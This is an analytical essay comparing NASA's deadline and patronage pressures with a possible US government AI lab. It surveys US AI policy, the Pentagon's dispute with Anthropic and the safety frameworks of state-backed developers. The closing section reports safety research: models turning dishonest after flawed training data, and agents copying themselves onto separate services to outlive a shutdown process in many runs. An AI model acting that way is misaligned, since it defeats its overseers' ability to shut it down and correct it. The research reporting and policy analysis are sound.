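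By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. It set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a section called Node 2. Sean O'Keefe, who had proposed the station's management plan while at the White House budget office, became head of NASA and closely followed progress towards that date. NASA kept the date even as other work fell behind, so it eventually had to fit ten flights into less than 16 months. Senior managers told investigators there was no undue pressure, but their staff disagreed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the evidence supported the staff.

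In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch. For the first time, NASA did not classify a major loss of this kind as an anomaly, and it postponed the deadline for finding the cause until after Columbia's next flight. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam hit its wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its way home, killing its crew of seven.

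The Node 2 deadline gave NASA a reason not to stop and investigate, but it may not have been decisive. Foam had broken off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights, some long before the deadline was set, and each shuttle had returned safely.

### Habits or political pressure?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes these failures mainly to habits at NASA that she calls the "normalization of deviance". When a shuttle returned with damage its designers had never intended, engineers studied it, judged it tolerable and came to see it as normal. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed their rules rather than breaking them to please politicians, but their idea of acceptable damage gradually changed.

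Their reasoning sounds sensible, but a series of successes is weak evidence of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, put the shuttle's risk at around 1 percent a flight. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, which is what the shuttle had before Challenger, is

$$0.99^{24} \approx 0.79.$$

If the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 0.98. If the risk were ten times as high, the chance would still be about 0.79. Twenty-four safe flights are therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk.

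Vaughan's account fits several facts that political pressure alone does not. Debris damaged shuttles from the first flight in 1981 onward, under four presidents and very different budgets. NASA's confidence in pure oxygen before the Apollo 1 fire followed the same pattern. The Columbia board reached a similar conclusion, but this is not independent support because, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report.

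The same NASA history lists "production pressures" among the causes in Vaughan's account, so her account does not exclude politics. Politicians' promises influenced how long engineers had to investigate a warning, and habit affected whether they still saw it as a warning. Managers at Thiokol, a private company, also came to accept the damaged seals, so such habits were not limited to the state. A private AI lab that had released a dozen models without a disaster could become just as complacent.

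### Jobs and the Space Launch System

By 2010 the shuttle was about to retire and President Barack Obama wanted to cancel the rocket meant to follow it, which threatened thousands of jobs. Congress responded with the NASA Authorization Act of 2010. The law required NASA to build the Space Launch System, a rocket that could lift at least 70 tons into orbit at first and 130 eventually, with the end of 2016 as the target for its main parts. It also required NASA to use the shuttle's contracts, workers and technology wherever practicable. Bill Nelson, by then a senator from Florida, was one of the law's main authors.

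The requirement to reuse shuttle contracts largely decided who would get the work. NASA manages the rocket from Alabama, Boeing builds its largest stage in Louisiana, engineers test the engines in Mississippi, the boosters come from Utah, and the launches take place in Florida. More than a thousand companies in over 40 states supply parts for the rocket, which critics call the "Senate Launch System".

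There was a reasonable public case for this, since proven engines should have saved money and a country that dismisses its rocket engineers may struggle to replace them. But the rocket first flew in November 2022, almost six years late. NASA's inspector general, Paul Martin, told Congress that year that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to launch, including the capsule and ground equipment, a price he called unsustainable. In 2023 the GAO reported that senior NASA officials considered the rocket unaffordable at its current cost. When the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to retire it after its third flight, Congress voted money for a fourth and a fifth.

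Patronage therefore created less pressure to finish quickly than prestige did, because a senator gains from a rocket factory every year it stays open, while Kennedy could gain from a Moon landing only once it happened. A lab that existed mainly to provide jobs would likewise have little reason to rush out a dangerous model.

It might still build that model badly. In 2024 the inspector general found that Boeing's plant in Louisiana had poor quality control and too few properly trained workers, and recommended financial penalties. NASA refused, saying the penalties would go beyond its contract. An owner that has to keep work in a particular place will find it hard to threaten a careless contractor with losing that work.

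### An AI lab with public milestones

A president could give a government AI lab a goal like the Moon landing, such as overtaking China by a set date. The president would not have to order the lab to skip tests, because its staff would see what the president wanted, as NASA's managers did in 1962. Chip makers and data-centre builders would also have reasons to tell the staff that the deadline could be met.

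The lab would be safer if the public date were later than its own target. In 1962 Webb was aiming for late 1967 or early 1968 but wanted some spare time before the end of the decade. His deputy, Hugh Dryden, opposed promising 1967 in public because NASA's first crewed programme had taken 39 months instead of the planned 18 to 24. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA could use the spare time to redesign the capsule without breaking Kennedy's promise. The space station managers had no spare time in 2003. A president might well refuse to set the later date, especially if the earlier one fell just before an election, when politicians have also wanted state banks to lend more.

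Patronage would matter too. Officials could spread research grants and computing contracts across the states. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, already has awards to distribute.

An AI lab's failures might be much less visible than NASA's. Millions of people saw Challenger break apart. NASA then grounded the shuttle for 32 months, and two public inquiries followed. If a government AI model helped a criminal attack a hospital's computers, investigators might never trace the attack to the model. Astronauts are also famous, and the nation mourns their deaths, but an AI model's victims could be unknown to the public and scattered over many countries.

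NASA kept flying the shuttle despite damaged seals and falling foam, but grounded it after crews died. An AI lab whose failures stayed hidden would have only warnings like the seals and foam, so it would need a rule that made it stop without a public disaster. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission wanted NASA to complete a list of inspections after each flight before it launched the next. An AI lab could similarly have to explain every serious test failure in one model before releasing its successor. That rule would be demanding for a lab in a race, and the public would see each delay but might not be told the reason.

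## What the US government has said and done about AI safety

NASA's managers inferred their priorities from what presidents said and funded. The staff of an American government AI lab would probably do the same, starting with the aims that officials have already stated and acted on. So far officials have dealt with frontier models as customers and regulators, so their record shows more about what they want from AI than about how they would run a lab. Nearly all the evidence comes from one administration, and a lab might outlast it.

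### A military strategy built around speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told military leaders that they were in a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Officials also use it to mean getting different offices to agree. Hegseth did not define the word, and he used it in a paragraph about how quickly the Pentagon learns and adopts new tools. He may have been ranking speed above AI safety or telling offices not to wait for one another. People who quote the sentence as an admission usually assume he meant AI alignment.

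The rest of the strategy favours speed on either reading. The Pentagon's digital and AI office must report every month on how fast seven leading projects put AI into use, and it ranks a longer list of projects "by speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Vendors must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, which is a primary purchasing criterion. The public text includes no measure of accidents or failed tests. The Energy Department made a similar mistake when it paid bonuses to weapons contractors who met their targets but had serious safety problems.

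Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. This includes many of the Pentagon's rules on AI, such as its directive on autonomous weapons, because they are the department's own policies. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that the department would treat barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks". He may have wanted faster tests rather than fewer, but the board is unlikely to add tests because its purpose is to remove barriers.

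Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The democratic case for this is that voters can replace a government but not an AI company's managers. However, the law is a poor guide to whether an AI system is good enough for a task. For example, an army could lawfully use a model to choose targets even if the model often chose the wrong ones.

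The strategy is mostly about using models that companies have already released, so it is weak evidence about whether the Pentagon would release a dangerous one. Delays can also get soldiers killed, and a mistake by an office chatbot is rarely disastrous. But one of the seven projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means finding and attacking targets.

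### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a memorandum from President Joe Biden's administration. The new memorandum calls for rapid adoption as strongly as the January strategy does, but has much more about whether AI systems work properly.

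| Subject | January strategy | June memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| New models | In use within 30 days of public release | Widely available "without delay" |
| Testing | Remove "blockers" in testing and certification | Rigorous testing; officials get 120 days to submit standard methods |
| Companies' limits | Contracts must allow "any lawful use" | No company may disable or materially change a system without the government's approval |
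| Research on control | None in the public text | A priority for agencies |
| Responsibility | One accountable leader for each leading project | Commanders and heads of agencies |

The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor and correct it. These are central problems of AI safety, and it would be valuable for a government lab to solve them.

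They are also the parts of safety that a military owner needs for its own purposes. A steerable model does what its commander wants, even if that harms other people. The memorandum leaves those harms to the law and to commanders' sense of responsibility. As in the nuclear programmes, the owner's forces get more protection than outsiders do.

The ban on disabling systems protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off a model during a battle, but it could also work against safety. A company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a delivered model would need the government's approval to fix it, and an agency in the middle of an operation might prefer to wait.

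In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum separately. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is the more favourable. He says the government depends on technology it cannot build itself, and he thinks it is sensible to require both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models on a voluntary basis. Testing will now be a term of the contract, and the government will build its own means of doing it. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law, and he thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides what the military may lawfully do with AI.

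Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House's rhetoric suggests. He welcomes the emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that this administration will honour it, because it has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, is harsher, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

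Nguyen is right that the text contains real safeguards, and the January strategy supports Horowitz's doubts about how officials will apply them. The Pentagon must carry out both documents. The new testing methods will be policy rather than statute, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive them unless the Pentagon limits the board's powers.

The memorandum's main means of enforcement would also not work on a government lab, because the government cannot cancel a contract with itself. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The threat of losing a contract could make a company take testing seriously.

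### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum's contract rules look like a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can select and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon did not seem worried by either limit at first. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

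That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a safety claim that tests could check. His objection to surveillance was more political, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

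On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

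Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The Pentagon based the designation on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who finished it after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the designation became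 final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as intended. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Notice & Comment reports.

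The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was applying a law about sabotage by "an adversary" and the appeals court was applying one about manipulation by "any person". But the judges also drew different conclusions from what appear to be the same events. Lin noted that Claude had refused requests from a health agency because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had helped solve the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the overseas operation.

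The appeals court was reluctant to interfere in military decisions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April the court weighed suspending the designation during an active military conflict against financial harm to one company, and refused to suspend it. If the government owned a lab with a military purpose, it could expect similar deference if anyone challenged its decisions in court.

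Soon after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

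Whichever court is right about the motive, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier after it refused to drop two limits, one of which rested on its tests of what its model could do safely. Michael said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission if it needed an exception, and the government had a serious argument that a commander who has to ask a supplier for permission is not fully in command. But a supplier who warns that a product is unfit for a task gives its customer useful information. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon was also free to choose another supplier without calling Anthropic a threat.

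A government lab would not depend on an outside supplier that could refuse. An engineer there who thought a model was unfit to control weapons could object but not prevent its use, just as Terence Price was right about the filters at Windscale but could not require them. The engineer might also keep quiet after seeing how the government treated Anthropic.

Katsas's reasoning also matters for how such a lab would train its models. Refusals make a model safer when a criminal asks it for help with a biological weapon, but they can make it less useful to officials. The lab could keep refusals in any version it gave the public and remove many of them from the government's own. That would be reasonable for a health agency studying diseases. With other government users, safety would depend on officials' judgement instead of the model's training.

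### When the government held models back

A week after Trump signed the June memorandum, his administration was more cautious than Anthropic about two of the company's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

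The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, which limited the model's help with tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. According to the law firm, the United States was not known to have used export controls this way before.

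According to the consultancy Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. The same day, Anthropic said it could give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations. The Commerce Department then lifted its controls, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

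Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restrictions on OpenAI as a sign of an industry-wide policy. That makes it unlikely that the government acted only out of its feud with Anthropic, which some people suspected it was continuing. The feud could still have affected how the government treated Anthropic, which received a legal order, while OpenAI limited its own release after government pressure.

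The government seems to have been motivated more by security than by safety. It sorted users by nationality, even though an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls. In export control, diversion means that goods reach people who are not supposed to have them. None of the reasons officials gave in public concerned a model deceiving its operators or escaping their control.

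This evidence is not conclusive, because the government had few other legal powers it could use quickly. An official who feared that criminals would attack hospitals with Fable 5 might have used export controls simply because they were available. Restricting a model that finds software weaknesses can also protect both the public and the state.

The withdrawal is still better evidence than any strategy document, because it had real drawbacks. Stratfor argues that such restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign customers. The administration accepted that risk during what it describes as a race. However, it was Anthropic that lost sales and faced its customers' anger. If the government had owned the company, it would have borne the loss itself and might have looked harder for a reason to keep the models available.

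Limiting a model's release is also different from limiting its development or use. A government lab that found a dangerous ability in its model could keep the model from the public while giving it to the army and starting work on a stronger one. That would reduce misuse by outsiders and preserve the lead, but it would do little to fix a flaw in the model. The June restrictions therefore don't show what the government would do if fixing its own lab's model could mean losing the lead.

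### Testing before release

Earlier in June, Trump signed an executive order to create a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, the order deals with the models' cybersecurity risks, which are only part of what a safety test would need to cover.

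The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that it contains the beginnings of a workable licensing system, because the government is to develop a benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found important parts of the process "undefined or inscrutable".

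After the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI, several observers stopped believing the system was voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author had predicted a compulsory approval system in all but name, and that events have proved him right. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the news site Transformer, calls the result "arbitrary, post-hoc" but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

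A secret standard might be justified for some tests, since publishing exactly how a model helps hackers could itself help hackers. But secrecy also lets officials treat similar companies differently without anyone being able to prove it. The danger would be greater with a government lab, since the president would control both the lab and its testers. Outsiders could not tell whether the lab had met the standard required of private companies.

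The system might not cover a secret lab, because it begins when a developer plans to release a model. A lab that built models only for the government could say it never planned a release. The June memorandum's testing rules would still apply when an agency adopted the model, but by then the lab would have finished training it and staff would already have used it.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

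In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later his department blocked access to two American models on national security grounds.

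The new names reflect what ministers wanted to be associated with more than what the institutes do. In July 2025 the British institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment, a kind of safety research. CAISI continued to test models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered models for such tests since 2024 and that many other leading labs later joined.

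CAISI now also evaluates foreign models, a task that has more to do with national advantage. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. A country needs to know how good its rivals' models are. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab cuts corners when it knows a rival is close, so measuring the gap could indirectly reduce safety.

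These institutes would be obvious places for a government lab to find safety staff, since they have relevant skills and experience with models from several companies. Their independence would be harder to preserve, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary also promotes American industry. In 2026 he was involved in discussions about federal stakes in AI companies.

### The Genesis Mission

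The closest thing to a large federal AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department is responsible for connecting supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a system called the American Science and Security Platform, which researchers would use to work on problems such as fusion energy, new materials and biotechnology. The department wants to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

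So far Genesis is mainly a programme for applying AI to science, and it relies heavily on private companies. In December 2025, 24 organizations signed agreements to work with it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It could train specialized scientific models without competing with those companies at the frontier. Its aims are also easier to defend as public benefits than competing to build the most capable chatbot, since markets often underfund basic research.

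However, the military role of Genesis has grown. In his January strategy, Hegseth promised to support and use the Genesis platform so that the armed forces benefit from its computing power and discoveries. In the June memorandum, Trump told the energy secretary to use Genesis to develop AI for national security missions. The programme began with science and security in its title, but it could move towards weapons without a new law or a new owner. Its scientists would then have two customers, including Hegseth's department, which has told its staff that speed wins.

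Funding limits what Genesis can do. The Energy Department announced more than $320 million in investments in December 2025 and offered another $293 million in March 2026 for teams working on its chosen problems. Together these are well under 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars in private AI investment that Hegseth's strategy mentions. The department's budget for new awards understates its resources, because it also has some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But it would need far more to run a frontier AI lab.

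The first awards went largely to groups involving the department's national laboratories, while the March competition invited teams from laboratories, universities and companies. The 17 laboratories are in more than a dozen states, so even a programme that chose purely on merit would spread its money widely. That spread gives Genesis broad support in Congress, much as NASA's contractors do for the Space Launch System. The laboratories were there long before Genesis, so the spread is not evidence of patronage. A better test would be whether equally good applications did better in states the president needed, similar to Sapienza's test of Italian loans.

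Trump's order for Genesis sets requirements for classification, cybersecurity and secure supply chains. These protect the platform from theft and sabotage, which is necessary for scientific models that could help design pathogens or explosives. They do not establish whether a model is safe to train or what should happen if it behaves unexpectedly.

The Energy Department has relevant experience. In 2025 its nuclear security agency worked with Anthropic on a filter to recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Lin recounts that after Trump's order in February 2026, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company. If those orders covered work like the filter, the government gave up some safety research to enforce its position in a dispute about control.

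## State-owned and state-backed AI developers today

The US government does not own a frontier lab, but other governments already own, fund or run organizations that build large AI models.

| Developer | Who controls it | A recent model | Signed the 2024 Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A research institute that Shanghai's government launched in 2020 | Intern-S2-Preview (2026) | No |
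| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | A non-profit institute with backing from Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Emu3.5 (2025) | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi | The emirate's government, through its research council | Falcon-H1 (2025) | Yes |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | The emirate's deputy ruler is chairman; a state fund holds a stake of undisclosed size | K2 Think V2 (2026), with a state university | Yes |
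| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | ALLaM 34B (2025) | No (founded in 2025) |
| Sberbank, Russia | The state, with 50 percent of the shares plus one | GigaChat Ultra (2025) | No |
| Apertus project, Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus 70B (2025) | No |

G42 is the hardest to classify. The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala did not disclose the size of its stake when it bought in, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Microsoft is a minority shareholder. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. He is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so a senior member of the government is in charge of the company regardless of who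 owns most of the shares.

This sample has only seven developers, two of them in the same city. Their models are well behind the best American ones, so they have had few chances to choose between safety and a lead. Only the Swiss developers work under a government that could realistically lose an election. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about electoral motives, but some about prestige and national advantage.

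### Promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, companies and institutes signed a set of voluntary promises at an AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists G42 and TII among the 16 original signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting the thresholds at which it would find risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

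*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-testing non-profit METR, shows that 12 of the eventual 20 signatories published a framework. Of the two signatories with state connections, G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the French summit, and TII had not published one. Among the 18 signatories not controlled by a government, 11 had published one. A state connection made no visible difference in these numbers, although two cases could hardly reveal one.

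G42 and TII both answer to Abu Dhabi's leaders, so state control cannot explain why G42 met the deadline and TII missed it. A more likely reason is that G42 depends more on Microsoft and the US government, and a safety framework would reassure both. Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, and the US government decides whether G42 can buy the most advanced chips.

Private companies also missed the deadline, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. In November 2026, its staff and the safety organization Concordia AI produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. If it counts as the document Zhipu promised, it was 21 months late.

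### What G42 has committed to

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve published frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria that it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that G42 came third with 24 percent, behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33) but ahead of Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). Only Anthropic scored higher than G42 on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

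However, a footnote discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, and a document is likely to score well when its writers' colleagues grade it. Stelling and colleagues also graded only what companies wrote, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it promises. Even the best scores were low. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that private labs' frameworks "have weak teeth", so G42 was not being compared with a high standard.

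G42's framework sets thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. G42's summary lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as "potential future additions". G42 therefore dealt first with misuse by outsiders and put off most of the problem of losing control of a model.

A Frontier AI Governance Board checks whether G42's models comply. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad names its four members, all G42 staff: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. The general counsel, Martin Edelman, also sits on the company's main board, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. The four would have to defy the sheikh to block a model he wanted to release. G42 has also promised yearly external reviews and a transparency report, which would be a better check if the reviewers were free to publish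 their findings.

In September 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon described K2 Think, a reasoning model from G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), as a step towards a stronger Emirati position in advanced technology, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025). The second version followed in January 2026. MBZUAI (2026) called it "fully sovereign" and made everything public, from the training data to the finished model.

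An open release of a model cannot be undone. For riskier models, G42's framework relies on real-time monitoring and filters, neither of which works once people can run a model on their own computers. The framework allows open release only for models without significant security risks. A 70-billion-parameter model probably qualifies, since much stronger models were already free to download. But MBZUAI signed no commitments in Seoul, so it is unclear whether G42's rules cover a model they build together.

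Abu Dhabi has also invested in frontier AI developers. MGX, an investment company that G42 and Mubadala founded and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). These stakes give the emirate a share of the profits from three rival labs but, as far as anyone knows, no say over their safety decisions. If Bostrom is right that foreign shareholders make a race less hostile, the stakes may make Abu Dhabi less anxious about American success, though it is still building its own models.

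### Models for a nation's own language

Humain, Sberbank and the Swiss universities give similar reasons for building models. They want AI that works well in their own languages and does not depend on a foreign company.

This can benefit the public. Apertus handles Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, too few for any company to serve profitably. Its developers also published the training data and left out websites whose owners had refused to let AI companies copy them. Apertus is close to what the social view predicts. Arabic and Russian have hundreds of millions of speakers, so companies are less likely to neglect them. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain, which suggests that prestige matters there too.

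Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat chatbot, is a state bank like those Sapienza and Dinç studied. The Russian state controls it, but private shareholders are entitled to almost half of its profits. In the Shleifer-Vishny model, a politician gets more out of a firm that the state controls and private shareholders partly own than out of one that the Treasury owns entirely. GigaChat might therefore avoid subjects the government dislikes, with private shareholders bearing part of the cost.

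None of these three developers is on METR's list of frameworks. This is only weak evidence that they have no framework, because the list also omits Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has one. Not having a framework would matter more if their models were stronger. Apertus's developers concentrated on copyright, privacy and offensive answers, which are more pressing problems for a model of its size than escape from human control.

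BAAI did more on extreme risks, though mainly by bringing people together. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Hosting such a meeting or signing its statement does not oblige a developer to delay a model.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its red lines

Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2020 (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). It is one of the state-backed bodies called New R&D Institutes, which have more freedom over hiring and pay than ordinary state institutes. According to China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, its stated aim is to be world-class and to "significantly advance the state of the art". LabIndex's *PJLab*, an unsigned profile, gives its annual budget as 5 to 8 billion yuan, or roughly $1 billion. Nobody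 has confirmed this figure, but even the top of the range would be a small fraction of what the leading American labs spend.

Around late 2024, the *Profile* from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, called state-backed labs like this one frontrunners in advanced AI. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have since built China's strongest models, and the laboratory has turned increasingly to models for scientists.

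Its director since July 2024, Zhou Bowen, came from IBM and the retailer JD.com. He wants to build artificial general intelligence and to see a larger share of AI investment go to safety. His best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which says that developers should improve capability and safety at the same rate, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other.

This is sensible as a slogan, but it does not specify how much capability a developer should give up for safety. The angle of a line on a graph depends on the units, and safety has no agreed unit, so almost any developer could choose a scale that put it on the diagonal.

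The laboratory's risk framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025, is more concrete. It has three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone and continue monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, release, or both until the risk is lower.

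A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied these zones to 18 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's opinions. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. They also found that newer models were getting less safe in some areas, including cyberattacks.

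The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. It also tested remedies and reported where they fell short. For example, when 1 to 5 percent of a model's additional training data was flawed, the model became dishonest about unrelated subjects, and cleaning the data only partly helped. Agents that learned from their own experience drifted towards unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection.

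One experiment tested whether an AI agent would copy itself to avoid a shutdown. The agent's service ran as several copies on a group of computers, and an outside process kept removing them. The process also removed any copies added in the same place, so the agent could survive only by setting up a separate service beyond the process's reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent. A large Qwen model from Alibaba never did, though it made extra copies in 80 percent of runs.

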